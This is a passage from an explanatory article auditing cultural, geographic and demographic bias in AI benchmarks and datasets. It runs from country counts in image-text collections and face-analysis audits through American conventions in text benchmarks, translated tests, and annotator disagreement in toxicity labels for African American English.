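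In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, an October 2026 audit that also covers text benchmarks, Nayeem and Rafiei counted references to countries in five image-text collections, using a fixed list of country names, nationality adjectives and selected cities. The United States came first in four of the collections, with 13.6% to 21.2% of the captions they could assign to a country.

A country's share of these captions was closely related to its share of world GDP, with a mean correlation of *r* = 0.78, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Nayeem and Rafiei used the logarithms of both shares so that a few giant economies would not dominate the result. On average, GDP share accounted for 61% of the variation between countries, and population share for only 25%. This doesn't show that wealth itself puts a country into a dataset, since rich countries also have more websites, companies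 and tourists.

In the fifth collection, CC12M, Iceland, which has fewer than 400,000 people, came first with 10.2%, just ahead of the United States with 10.0%. Nayeem and Rafiei suggest that repeated web pages or captions might be responsible, but their matching rules suggest a simpler explanation. The program converts all text to lower case and searches for country names in several languages, including German, in which Iceland is "Island". Nayeem and Rafiei describe a filter for common words among city names but none for country names, and without one, any English caption about an island would count as a reference to Iceland. Because a country's name scores 4 points and an adjective of nationality only 3, the program would even assign "a Greek island" to Iceland. Basu and colleagues, who used a language model to interpret names in context, found the United States and the United Kingdom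 in the lead in CC12M. The GDP correlation excludes countries with fewer than a million people, so Iceland's own figure does not affect it.

Even a correct match doesn't establish where a photograph was taken. These rules count "French toast" as a reference to France and "Japanese garden" as a reference to Japan, even if both were photographed in Oregon. Nayeem and Rafiei say that they measured which countries the text mentions, not where the images or their authors come from.

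Captions that name no place are a larger problem. They made up 55% to 58% of the captions in Basu and colleagues' three datasets, and over 80% of those for kitchens. Someone who posts a picture of a kitchen in Ohio has little reason to mention the United States. If people name a country mainly when it seems worth remarking on, caption counts will understate the share of images from countries that web users take for granted. Neither team could measure this effect. In the audits, rich, English-speaking countries are heavily over-represented relative to population, but any one country's estimated share depends a lot on the method.

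### Soap in Nepal and soap in Britain

DeVries and colleagues tested six object-recognition systems for unequal performance on Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. Each photograph comes with the family's monthly consumption, adjusted for local prices. Five of the systems were commercial services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, and the sixth was a model trained on public data. The test covered 117 kinds of object. Human annotators, all in the United States, judged an answer correct if any of a system's first five guesses matched the label.

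Accuracy was about 10% lower for households living on less than $50 a month than for those on more than $3,500, and all six systems showed the same pattern. It was about 15 percentage points lower for items in Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those in the United States. The guesses for a picture of soap from a home in Nepal included "cheese", "bread" and "cake", while those for soap in a British home included "sink" and "soap dispenser". The British soap was beside a sink, which may have helped as much as the soap itself.

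Some of these errors may come from the labels. Dollar Street sometimes names an object by its purpose, so "refrigerator" can mean pots that a family uses to keep food cool. A system that answers "pot" is then counted as wrong, although it has described the picture correctly. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) relabeled the collection to separate what an object is from what it is used for. A straw mat labeled "bed" also received the name "straw mat" and the description "object used for sleeping". CLIP's scores depended less on income when the labels described functions. Part of the measured gap therefore comes from how the test names objects, and not only from what the models can recognize.

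### Whether better scores have narrowed the gap

In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) compared 98 models, from older image classifiers to large versions of CLIP. Models with higher ImageNet scores were also more accurate on Dollar Street images from both Africa and Europe. But accuracy rose almost twice as fast for the European homes, and the accuracy gap between the two continents more than tripled from the weakest models to the best.

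Some widening is expected when scores start low. If accuracy doubles everywhere, from 10% to 20% in Europe and from 5% to 10% in Africa, the gap grows from 5 to 10 percentage points, although the ratio between the two scores stays the same. On GeoDE, a second worldwide collection of everyday objects, ImageNet scores did not predict the size of the gap. The gaps were also much smaller, at 6.5 points for the best CLIP model compared with 17.0 on Dollar Street. So the result is strong evidence that progress on ImageNet did not close geographic gaps, but weaker evidence that it generally widens them.

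Wang and colleagues later tested whether more data would help. They trained models on 1, 10 and 100 billion different image-text pairs while keeping the total amount of training the same. Their largest model had these results, in percent for accuracy and percentage points for the gaps:

| Result | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 70.4 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
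| Accuracy at locating Dollar Street photos | 35.4 | 40.9 | 46.3 |
| Accuracy at recognizing Dollar Street objects | 50.0 | 51.4 | 52.6 |
| Dollar Street gap between income levels | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| GeoDE gap between regions | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The last tenfold increase in data hardly helped on ImageNet, but it made the model noticeably better at telling where a photograph came from. Wang and colleagues count this as a gain in cultural diversity, but it is a different skill from recognizing what is in a poor family's kitchen. On that task, the gap between income levels stayed at about 32 points. They conclude that more data reduces disparities. This holds for GeoDE, but on Dollar Street only the smallest of their three models improved clearly. These gaps can't be compared with the 10% that DeVries and colleagues found, because the newer tests allow one guess instead of five and translate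 Dollar Street's topics into ImageNet's categories.

SigLIP 2 shows much the same pattern. One version recognized 55.2% of the Dollar Street objects, up from 52.1% for its predecessor, but Tschannen and colleagues reported little or no benefit when they compared results by income. They had more success with a bias they had filtered the data to reduce. The older model associated random pictures with men rather than women over 85% of the time, and the new one about 57%.

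*STAMP* (2026), which presents a method for predicting how well image models will do on unfamiliar data, reports results on a 1,600-image version of Dollar Street. Models ranked in nearly the same order by ImageNet accuracy as by Dollar Street accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.90, which supports Hardt's point that rankings carry over. The models that the method rated higher did better for every income group, but the improvement was larger for richer homes.

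A more direct remedy is to train on the missing kinds of pictures. Richards and colleagues took a model trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer, which turns visual features into labels, on some of the Dollar Street photographs. On the rest, accuracy rose from 23% to 77%, and the gap between regions fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. Much of this improvement may come from learning Dollar Street's own labels. The results on GeoDE are more convincing because none of its pictures were in the retraining data. Accuracy there rose from 65% to 77%, and the gap fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points. This was an early experiment on one model, but it suggests that the original model's visual features already held much of the necessary information and were not being matched to the right labels.

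### Faces and the categories for them

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru began their study of bias in face analysis, *Gender Shades* (2018), by examining the make-up of two face benchmarks, IJB-A and Adience. They assigned each person one of six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. The three lighter types accounted for 79.6% of the people in IJB-A and 86.2% in Adience. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience.

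Buolamwini and Gebru then collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, so that the groups would be closer in size. They used the portraits to test commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that label a face as male or female. The programs' highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The gap also appeared among the South African members alone, so differences between countries' official photographs are unlikely to explain it.

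An unbalanced benchmark can hide such a gap. If a program is wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of everyone else, its overall error on a set with Adience's mix is only about 3.3%. The study could not show that unbalanced training data had caused the errors, because the companies had not published their data.

All three companies soon released better versions. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's program, which the first study had not included, was wrong about 31.4% of them. The comparison suggests that publishing results by group and naming the companies did more to reduce errors than the field's general progress, though this was not a controlled experiment.

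Newer benchmarks test other tasks and use different categories. Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026) built *UFPR-PEs* to test face recognition, the task of identifying whose face is in a picture. It contains 547,519 images from public videos of 5,103 Brazilian politicians, and the program has to find each person among 70,861 official portraits. The race labels come from the politicians' own declarations in election records, which use the Brazilian census categories. One category is *parda*, which 45.3% of Brazilians chose in 2022. It refers to appearance and social perception rather than descent, and has no equivalent in the American and European categories that most earlier benchmarks use.

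The one model they tested identified 99.97% of the easy images and 98.97% of the medium ones, with little difference between groups. It identified 19.10% of the hard images, which made up about 5% of the total. On these, it did best for white politicians, followed by Black and *parda* politicians with similar results, and worst for "yellow" (people of East Asian origin) and indigenous politicians. When the test allowed for people who were not in the portrait collection, the model was instead most accurate for indigenous politicians.

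The grouping by difficulty makes these results hard to interpret. Diano and colleagues sorted images by how closely they matched the person's official portrait, as scored by a face-recognition model. Images with low scores count as "hard", but a score can be low because the video is blurred or because the model handles that kind of face badly. If a model is less accurate on one group, more of that group's images end up in the hard set, and comparing groups within each set misses that part of the problem. The share of each group's images that fall in the hard set would be a useful result in itself.

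Self-declaration avoids having strangers or software guess a person's race, but Diano and colleagues note that electoral quotas and public funding may influence what candidates declare. Politicians are also all adults, and they are not a random sample of Brazilians.

They are also in the dataset because their videos were public. Diano and colleagues had an ethics committee's approval and restrict access to academic researchers, but they report written consent only from the people pictured in the paper. In contrast, the 1,981 people in Sony AI's FHIBE (2025) agreed to this use of their pictures, were paid and can withdraw later. The dataset contains 10,318 images of people from 81 countries and territories, who also reported their own pronouns, age and ancestry. Its detailed annotations can help researchers find and explain differences in accuracy. In Sony's tests, some models were less accurate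 for people who use "she/her" pronouns, partly because their hairstyles varied more.

Getting consent makes such a dataset expensive, and therefore small. FHIBE has about 24 people per country on average, too few to say much about most countries separately. Broad ancestry groups are larger but combine people who may have little in common. Participants choose their own answers, but only to questions the researchers wrote. *Gender Shades* was also limited by the categories its researchers chose. It sorted everyone into two genders and two groups of skin types, which was enough to expose a large error but could not show, for example, how the programs treat people who are neither men nor women.

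Better representation can also do harm that accuracy figures don't measure. Denton and colleagues warn that collecting more data from people who are already under heavy surveillance can expose them further. More accurate face recognition is plainly an improvement for someone whose phone fails to unlock, but it may not be for someone whom the police follow by camera. FHIBE's participants consented to the use of their own pictures, but the people whom a system later identifies may never have agreed to anything.

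## Whose language and facts the standard text benchmarks test

Text is easier to audit than photographs because writers' habits show in it, such as whether they write *color* or *colour* and use miles or kilometres.

### American conventions in questions and answers

In the text half of their audit, Nayeem and Rafiei searched 11 widely used English benchmarks for four kinds of convention: spelling, date order, the 12- or 24-hour clock, and units of measurement. Their program counted each match as either American (*center*, April 21, 7:00 pm, 5 miles) or other (*centre*, 21 April, 19:00, 8 kilometres). They then calculated

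American share = A / (A + O)

where A is the number of American matches and O the number of others. The share ranged from 62.4% in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, to 94.4% in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

This calculation ignores every item without a match. Only 7.6% of TruthfulQA's items contain any of these conventions, so the highest share in the audit describes about one item in 13. Spelling also accounts for much of the pattern. When Nayeem and Rafiei counted only dates, times and units, three benchmarks had more non-American matches than American ones:

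| Benchmark | Task | Items with any convention (%) | American share without spelling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 7.6 | 90.5 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school math problems | 25.4 | 83.3 |
| SVAMP | Reworded arithmetic problems | 9.3 | 80.0 |
| WinoGrande | Working out whom or what a pronoun refers to | 6.0 | 77.2 |
| DROP | Questions about a passage, often with arithmetic | 78.1 | 72.3 |
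| HellaSwag | Choosing how an everyday scene continues | 38.1 | 71.2 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 44.9 | 68.9 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 26.6 | 66.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 37.8 | 47.3 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 65.9 | 44.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | Grade-school science questions | 18.7 | 22.5 |

The reversals probably come from metric units, which scientists and doctors use in the United States too. ARC-Challenge has the lowest share in the table, yet its questions come from American schools. The program also makes the opposite mistake by counting "7:00 pm" as American, although people in Britain and India write it too. The matches therefore show which forms a benchmark contains, but they are a poor guide to where its questions came from. Nayeem and Rafiei give no comparable figure for English as a whole, so we can't tell how over-represented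 American usage is.

The mix of conventions would matter less if scoring rules accepted every valid form. To test this, Nayeem and Rafiei took correct answers, changed only the spelling, date order or time format, and scored both versions by the benchmark's own rules. DROP's strictest rule, exact match, gives credit only if an answer is identical to a reference answer after light cleaning. Under this rule, all the original answers got full credit, but only 33.3% of the changed ones did.

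This result comes from 12 pairs of answers to 11 questions. Nayeem and Rafiei started with 23 candidates and dropped 11 whose original wording did not earn full credit, so the starting score of 100% reflects how they chose the pairs. Of the 12 reworded answers, four kept their credit and eight lost it, a drop of 66.7 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from 36.4 to 92.3. They calculated the interval by drawing 11 questions at random from the original 11, allowing repeats, and recomputing the drop, 10,000 times. With so few questions, each pair is worth about 8 points, and a draw that repeats two or three of the same questions can give a very different result. The experiment shows that DROP rejects some valid answers, but not how much this lowers any model's score, because they didn't test any models.

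DROP also has a partial-credit score, F1, based on the words that two answers share. If *p* is the fraction of the given answer's words that appear in the reference, and *r* is the fraction of the reference's words that appear in the given answer, then

F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*)

"21 April 2025" has the same words as "April 21, 2025", so it gets full credit. "City centre" shares one of its two words with "city center", so *p*, *r* and F1 are all 0.5. In the experiment, the average F1 fell from 100% to 77.2%, entirely because of the six spelling changes.

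Other scoring rules are less sensitive to wording. One of TruthfulQA's methods counts an answer as correct if it is more similar to a correct reference answer than to an incorrect one. With two common similarity measures, 97% of the 33 answers counted as correct both before and after rewording. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU avoid the problem because the model only has to pick an option.

### Who writes the questions and whom they concern

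In *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) reviewed the papers that introduced 30 popular benchmarks for question answering and reading comprehension, and analyzed the contents of 20 of the benchmarks. Half of the 30 relied on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of the 29 papers whose benchmarks involved human annotators, 17 gave no information about the annotators' backgrounds, and none reported their age, gender or ethnicity. The four papers that named a country or region all named the United States, Canada or North America.

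Researchers from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle co-wrote 13 of the 30 papers. All but one of the benchmarks are only in English, and 18 papers never state the language. Two thirds of the papers use "diverse" or "diversity" to describe things like topics or vocabulary, but none use either word to describe people.

Kraft and colleagues used Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, to look up the people and places mentioned in the questions. In BoolQ, 56% of the places were in the United States and 9% in the United Kingdom, the next most common country. In StrategyQA, a test of multi-step reasoning, the shares were 31% and 15%. Benchmarks built from Wikipedia mentioned far more men than women, including DROP, whose passages are about American football games and history.

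Some of this skew comes from the sources. BoolQ's questions are real Google searches, so they reflect what people searching in English wanted to know. A history test with equal numbers of men and women would have to depart from most written history. Sources don't explain the skew in CommonsenseQA, because its writers made up everyday situations in which gender usually makes no difference. Even so, 179 of its questions contain "he", "man" or "his", compared with 49 that contain "she", "woman", "her" or "hers". Kraft and colleagues could not test whether the writers' backgrounds explain such patterns, because the papers disclose too little about the writers.

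Documentation is even vaguer about whom the scores are for. Nayeem and Rafiei graded the documentation of 16 resources: the 11 text benchmarks and the five image-text collections whose captions they audited. A topic scored 0 if the documentation omitted it, 1 if the documentation only mentioned it, and 2 if the documentation provided something a reader could inspect, such as a data field or a scoring rule. All 16 resources got a 2 for where their content came from but only a 1 for their target users or target population. For information about annotators, nine got a 1 and seven got a 0.

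The contrast is partly a result of the grading. Naming an exam or a website was enough for a 2 on sources, but it is less clear what an inspectable record of target users would look like. The image-text collections also serve mainly as training data, so it is rather odd to ask whom their scores represent. But the gap matters for the text benchmarks. A hospital administrator can learn from the documentation that MedQA's questions come from medical exams and still have no way to check whether a good score applies to the hospital's own patients.

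As a remedy, Nayeem and Rafiei propose that every benchmark's documentation answer six questions:

- Source users: who produced the content, and through what process?
- Target users: which people, settings or claims should the scores represent?
- Annotators: who supplied the labels or reference answers, and what do we know about their expertise, location, recruitment and pay?
- Local conventions: which spellings, date formats, units, currencies and varieties of the language appear?
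- Scoring: how does the scorer treat valid alternative answers?
- Metadata: which web addresses, language tags or geographic fields can others use to check all this?

For DROP, the answers would include that the passages are about American football and history, that the annotators were in North America, and that exact-match scoring counts some valid spellings and date orders as wrong. A longer version of the checklist also covers known gaps and uses the makers advise against.

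Such a checklist takes little effort, and it directly addresses false universality. But it doesn't change the benchmark's questions, and Nayeem and Rafiei don't test whether people read scores more carefully when they have this information. A benchmark's makers may also list "English speakers worldwide" as the target population without checking whether the benchmark works for them.

### How much of MMLU needs Western knowledge

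MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and developers often translate it to test models in other languages. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators review 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 2,850 in all. At least three annotators judged whether each question required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect to answer, and the majority decided.

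They found that 792 questions, or 28%, did. Most of these were in the humanities, where the annotators marked 442 of 650 questions, compared with 23 of 950 in science, technology and mathematics. The questions in one subject, Moral Scenarios, specify that the model should judge by US moral standards. Among the questions linked to a single culture, 86.5% were about Western culture and 4% about South Asian culture, the next largest group. Among those linked to a single region, 64.5% were about North America and 20.4% about Europe.

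The 28% includes questions about every culture and region, although Singh and colleagues sometimes describe all of it as requiring Western knowledge. If about 85% of these questions are Western, as the labels suggest, the share requiring Western knowledge is closer to 24%. Both figures are averages over subjects, not exact shares of the full test, because the sample took equal numbers of questions from large and small subjects. Someone who uses a translated MMLU to choose a model for Nigeria is partly selecting for knowledge of American law and history.

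Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models from 2024 in 42 languages, first on the full sample, then separately on the culturally specific questions and on the rest. Compared with the full-sample ranking, the culturally specific questions produced an average of 5.7 rank changes per language, totaling 7.3 places. The other questions produced 3.4 changes, totaling 3.7 places. Since 7.3 places is only about half a place per model, the ranking on culturally specific questions was still very similar to the full-sample ranking.

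Even this modest difference may not be due to culture. The culturally neutral questions make up 72% of the sample they are compared with, so the ranking of models on them was bound to stay closer to the overall ranking. A random set of 792 questions would be a fairer comparison. The subjects also differ: 56% of the culturally specific questions come from the humanities, while 45% of the neutral ones come from science, technology and mathematics. A model that is good at humanities would rank higher on the first set wherever the questions came from. The large models in the study were more accurate on the culturally specific questions (66.8%) than on the neutral ones (61.6%), which Singh and colleagues attribute to the mix of subjects. In a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind, accuracy was lower on the culturally specific questions. They report that rankings still varied more on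 those questions, which suggests that the size of the sets doesn't fully explain the difference.

### SimpleQA and the founding of Colombian towns

OpenAI's SimpleQA tests whether models can recall facts without looking them up. It has 4,326 short questions, each meant to have a single indisputable answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) explains that the questions are short because this makes the answers easy to grade, and it leaves open whether models that score well are also accurate in longer answers. It also lists the variety of topics among the benchmark's strengths.

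*Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) examines all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA and identifies 362 that refer to the Global South, a common term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Of these, 128 are about Colombia, and 117 of the Colombian questions ask when a municipality, such as Sonsón in Antioquia, was founded. Without the questions about Colombia, the Global South's share of the benchmark falls from 8.4% to 5.4%. Counting questions by country would therefore make SimpleQA look broader than it is. The Colombian questions are also a narrow test of knowledge about Colombia. An official founding date is easy to grade, but it leaves out the place's history before it became a municipality.

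Zahra and colleagues say that one contributor wrote all 117 questions, which is plausible but hard to establish. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) counts 119 such questions and also suggests that one person may have written many of the near-duplicates, but it notes that OpenAI did not publish contributor IDs.

Haas and colleagues, who work at Google, made a cleaned-up version with 1,000 questions. Removing questions that shared a source or closely resembled another eliminated 38% of the original set. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.4% on the new version, slightly below its 55.1% on the original. This suggests that the repetition did little to distort that model's overall score, though the comparison isn't a clean test because the researchers had preferred to keep harder questions. They also removed hundreds of questions because the publishers of the source pages restrict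 AI companies' use of their sites, so publishers' choices helped determine which facts stayed in the test.

Zahra and colleagues' main claim is that verifying the answer to any SimpleQA question requires English-language archives, but their own scores contradict it. They rated each question from 0 to 2 on six dimensions, where higher scores mean greater cultural narrowness. On the evidence dimension, 0 means that sources exist in several language traditions, 1 means that sources are mainly English but alternatives exist, and 2 means that only English archives can supply the answer. They gave all 4,326 questions a 1, so by their own definition every question has alternatives to English sources.

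They say they chose 1 because a few questions have non-English Wikipedia pages. But this would justify a 1 for those questions and a 2 for the rest. Their evidence for the claim is that the questions are in English and that almost all of the 15,401 source links appear to lead to English pages. Only 159 links go to Wikipedia in other languages, and 72 of those are Spanish pages on Colombian municipalities. But their breakdown has no category for other non-English websites, so it can't show how many there are. A link also shows only where a contributor found an answer, and the same fact may be available elsewhere. One SimpleQA question asks when the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born, which someone could presumably look up in Arabic or French.

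The uniform score also accounts for most of the difference between SimpleQA and a better test, 50 questions that Zahra and colleagues wrote on subjects such as oral traditions and non-Western mathematics. Adding up the six dimensions, SimpleQA averaged 1.78 and the new questions 0.64. But 1.00 of SimpleQA's total is the uniform score, and all 50 new questions got a 0 on that dimension. Without it, the averages are 0.78 and 0.64, and with only 50 new questions a gap this small could easily be due to chance. They also gave the uniform 1 to all 600 conversations they sampled from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, although almost a quarter of those were not in English.

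The rating has other problems. When two people rated 52 of the questions separately, they agreed less often than chance would predict on two of the six dimensions, even after discussing their differences. Questions about the Global South also tend to get worse scores. One of the eight questions with the worst total is about when the politician Fazal Ilahi Chaudhry became Speaker of Pakistan's National Assembly. Adding more questions about Pakistani politics would therefore make SimpleQA less culturally responsive by this measure. Zahra and colleagues say that the score depends on the kind of knowledge a question requires and not on its topic. That position is coherent, but it makes the score little use for judging how well a benchmark covers the world.

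A more limited version of their criticism is well supported. SimpleQA tests written facts that have one accepted answer, and encyclopedias are the main source for 72.8% of its questions. Some newer tests are stricter. One part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) requires Wikipedia to support every answer. Its makers chose this rule because models have probably seen Wikipedia in training, so a wrong answer is more likely to be a failure of recall. This makes sense for measuring recall, but such a test can't reveal gaps in models' knowledge that come from gaps in Wikipedia.

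### Translated tests and local ones

Translating an existing benchmark is a fast way to test models in more languages, but the translated test can be poor. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues checked this for Icelandic in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026). Three of them, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, rated samples from 12 benchmarks as valid, flawed or severely flawed. None of the three rated any of the 250 items from the machine-translated HellaSwag as valid. In the translated MMLU, they rated less than 10% of the sample as valid, though it had only 28 items. They found no severely flawed items in the sample from WinoGrande, which people had translated and adapted to Iceland.

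Some of the errors change what a question tests. One translation of ARC-Challenge gives people Icelandic names, so a question about the process that Louis Pasteur invented is instead about "Louis Guðmundsson". Another version contains an item that consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. The Belebele paper says that only human translators worked on its reading test, which covers many languages. But the Icelandic version translates the country Turkey, the correct answer to one question, as the word for the bird.

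Ingimundarson and colleagues knew which tests were machine-translated, which may have influenced their ratings. They also did not measure whether the errors changed any model's score or rank. A model may still answer a clumsily worded question correctly, but a wrong reference answer penalizes every model that gets the question right. Translation quality also depends on how carefully people use the tools. Two Icelandic versions of ARC-Challenge were both translated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, but 55% of the sampled items in one were valid, compared with 20% in the other.

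Machine translation can even make models look better than they are. Singh and colleagues compared human and machine translations of the culturally specific MMLU questions in three languages. In French, models generally did better on the human translations. In Yoruba, a West African language with much less text online, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly better on the machine translations. Singh and colleagues think this is because much of the Yoruba text that models learn from is itself machine-translated. If so, a machine-translated test rewards a model for knowing a kind of Yoruba that Yoruba speakers don't use.

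Better translation would solve these problems, but it wouldn't change what the questions are about. An Icelandic translation of ARC-Challenge would still include a question about why it rarely rains in Nevada. *MSQA* (2026), which introduces a set of questions from local sources in several languages, makes the same objection to translations of MMLU.

Some researchers have used local exams instead, but *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) points out that these are fairly small and mostly test general knowledge such as science. That isn't necessarily a defect, since Korean students need to learn science too, but it means a high total score on a Korean exam can hide weak knowledge of Korea.

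Questions written about one country avoid this. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a test of knowledge about Korean culture, uses questions and answers that people wrote or selected. The paper also reports that models rank quite differently on Chinese SimpleQA than on the original, and that Chinese models often beat the leading international ones. This is stronger evidence against the idea that rankings carry over between benchmarks than the small shifts on MMLU are. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of culture, though, because the two tests differ in language as well as subject matter.

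### What a culture benchmark counts as culture

Many newer benchmarks test cultural knowledge or sensitivity directly. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examines a hand-picked group of these and distinguishes four ways of treating culture: as facts to know (such as holiday foods), as preferences that surveys can measure, as stereotypes to avoid (as in BBQ), and as something people do and negotiate in particular situations. Anthropologists generally prefer the last, while most of the well-known benchmarks use facts or preferences.

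AlKhamissi and colleagues identify six recurring faults:

- taking material from platforms such as Reddit and Wikipedia, whose users are disproportionately Western, urban and male
- treating each country as one culture
- letting a few annotators stand for a whole group
- reducing moral judgment to survey answers
- treating the majority view as the correct one
- removing the context that gives a situation its meaning

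Their paper describes the group as 20 benchmarks, but its table lists 21. The table marks 20 for relying on skewed platforms, 16 for how they use annotators, and six for equating countries with cultures. SeaExam, for example, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. These counts are rough, because AlKhamissi and colleagues criticize BBQ and another benchmark, CASA, for lacking context without marking either for this in the table. They meant the study as a close reading of selected cases, so the counts are weak evidence about culture benchmarks in general.

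The objection to using countries as the unit is strongest for customs and values. Two people in the same city may disagree about arranged marriage, and a migrant may have more in common with relatives abroad than with the neighbors. But for emergency numbers, school systems and tax law, the country is usually the right unit, and AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that it can be useful for some purposes. A quiz on such facts covers little of Japanese culture, but the patient with chest pain in JHealthBench-L needed a model that would recommend calling 119, Japan's emergency number.

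Disagreement is harder to deal with. Suppose 60 of 100 people in a town think it rude to refuse a second helping of food, and 40 don't. A benchmark that uses the majority view marks "rude" as correct and penalizes the most accurate answer, which is that opinions differ. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend recording such disputes as part of the data and using open-ended scenarios in place of fixed answers, but they don't show how to score the responses. If the benchmark simply accepts both answers, a model that knows nothing about the town gets full marks for guessing. Grading the model on how well it describes the split would be better, but the benchmark's makers would then have to survey enough people in the town to estimate it.

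## Whose judgment counts as the correct answer

Some questions, such as whether a comment is toxic, have no answer that can be looked up. For these, dataset makers usually ask several annotators and publish only the majority's view as the reference answer, so few datasets record disagreement among annotators.

### What a majority vote removes

Suppose five annotators judge two posts. Annotators 4 and 5 speak the dialect of post 1, and the other three don't.

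| Annotator | Speaks the dialect | Post 1 | Post 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Toxic | Toxic |
| 2 | No | Toxic | Toxic |
| 3 | No | Toxic | Toxic |
| 4 | Yes | Acceptable | Toxic |
| 5 | Yes | Acceptable | Toxic |
| Published label | | Toxic | Toxic |

Both posts have the same published label, "toxic", although everyone objected to post 2 and neither speaker of the dialect objected to post 1. A model trained on these labels learns to call both posts toxic, and a benchmark that uses them marks "acceptable" as a wrong answer for post 1.

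Majority voting works well when a question has a right answer and annotators sometimes miss it. If each of five annotators is right with probability *q*, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

P = *q*⁵ + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + 10*q*³(1 − *q*)²

If five annotators each have an independent 80% chance of labeling an item correctly, their majority vote is correct 94% of the time, so voting removes most careless mistakes. But the same formula applies when nobody is mistaken. If 60% of a population sincerely find a post toxic and 40% don't, a majority of five people chosen at random will label it toxic 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 will do so about 98% of the time. Hiring more annotators therefore makes the label more repeatable, but also makes it more likely that the view of the 40% will be missing from the data.

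### African American English and toxicity labels

Online platforms use classifiers to find hateful or abusive posts. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined African American English (AAE), a variety of English common among Black Americans but not limited to them, in two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train such classifiers. In the smaller collection, at least three annotators had judged whether each of about 25,000 tweets was hate speech, offensive or neither. The more a tweet's wording resembled AAE, the more likely it was to be labeled "offensive" (*r* = 0.42).

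A classifier trained on this collection wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive tweets in the English more typical of white users. Yet its accuracy was higher for AAE, at 94.3% compared with 87.5% for the other group. Annotators had labeled most of the AAE tweets offensive, so, as with the Adult dataset, one answer was nearly always right for one group. The 46.3% figure is also calculated as if those labels were correct. If annotators wrongly labeled a tweet offensive and the classifier flagged it too, it counted as a correct prediction, so the real rate of wrongful flags may be higher.

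The problem extended beyond these collections. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets. All of the classifiers tended to label AAE tweets as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English.

To test whether annotators' lack of information affected the labels, Sap and colleagues had new annotators rate 1,351 tweets under three conditions. Some saw only the tweet, some also saw its likely dialect, and some were asked to consider the author's likely race. Annotators who saw only the tweet judged that tweets in African American English (AAE) could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings. The share fell to 33.1% among those shown the dialect and 30.1% among those asked to consider race. So some of the original labels probably reflected unfamiliarity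 with the dialect. But people may also have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. About 75% of the annotators were white, so the experiment doesn't show how AAE speakers would have rated the tweets.

In a later study, *Annotators with Attitudes*, some of the same researchers looked at annotators' beliefs as well as their race (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021). They asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts. Those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists, were much less likely to rate anti-Black posts as racist (*r* = −0.57). Black annotators found these posts only slightly more offensive than white annotators did (averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5).

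In the first study, which had only five posts in African American English (AAE), Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found those posts. In a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, conservative annotators rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did, though the effects were small. These results suggest that recruiting equal numbers of Black and white annotators would not by itself remove the bias against AAE, since race can be a poor predictor of how someone will judge a post.

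Labels like these can affect many later evaluations. Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service from Alphabet's Jigsaw, learned from crowdsourced labels, and the widely used benchmark RealToxicityPrompts uses it to score language models' outputs. Branford and Kraft point out that the API has become an accepted standard despite its known biases and planned shutdown. A developer who runs this benchmark relies on the judgments of annotators they didn't choose and may know nothing about.

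### Whose judgments the labels match

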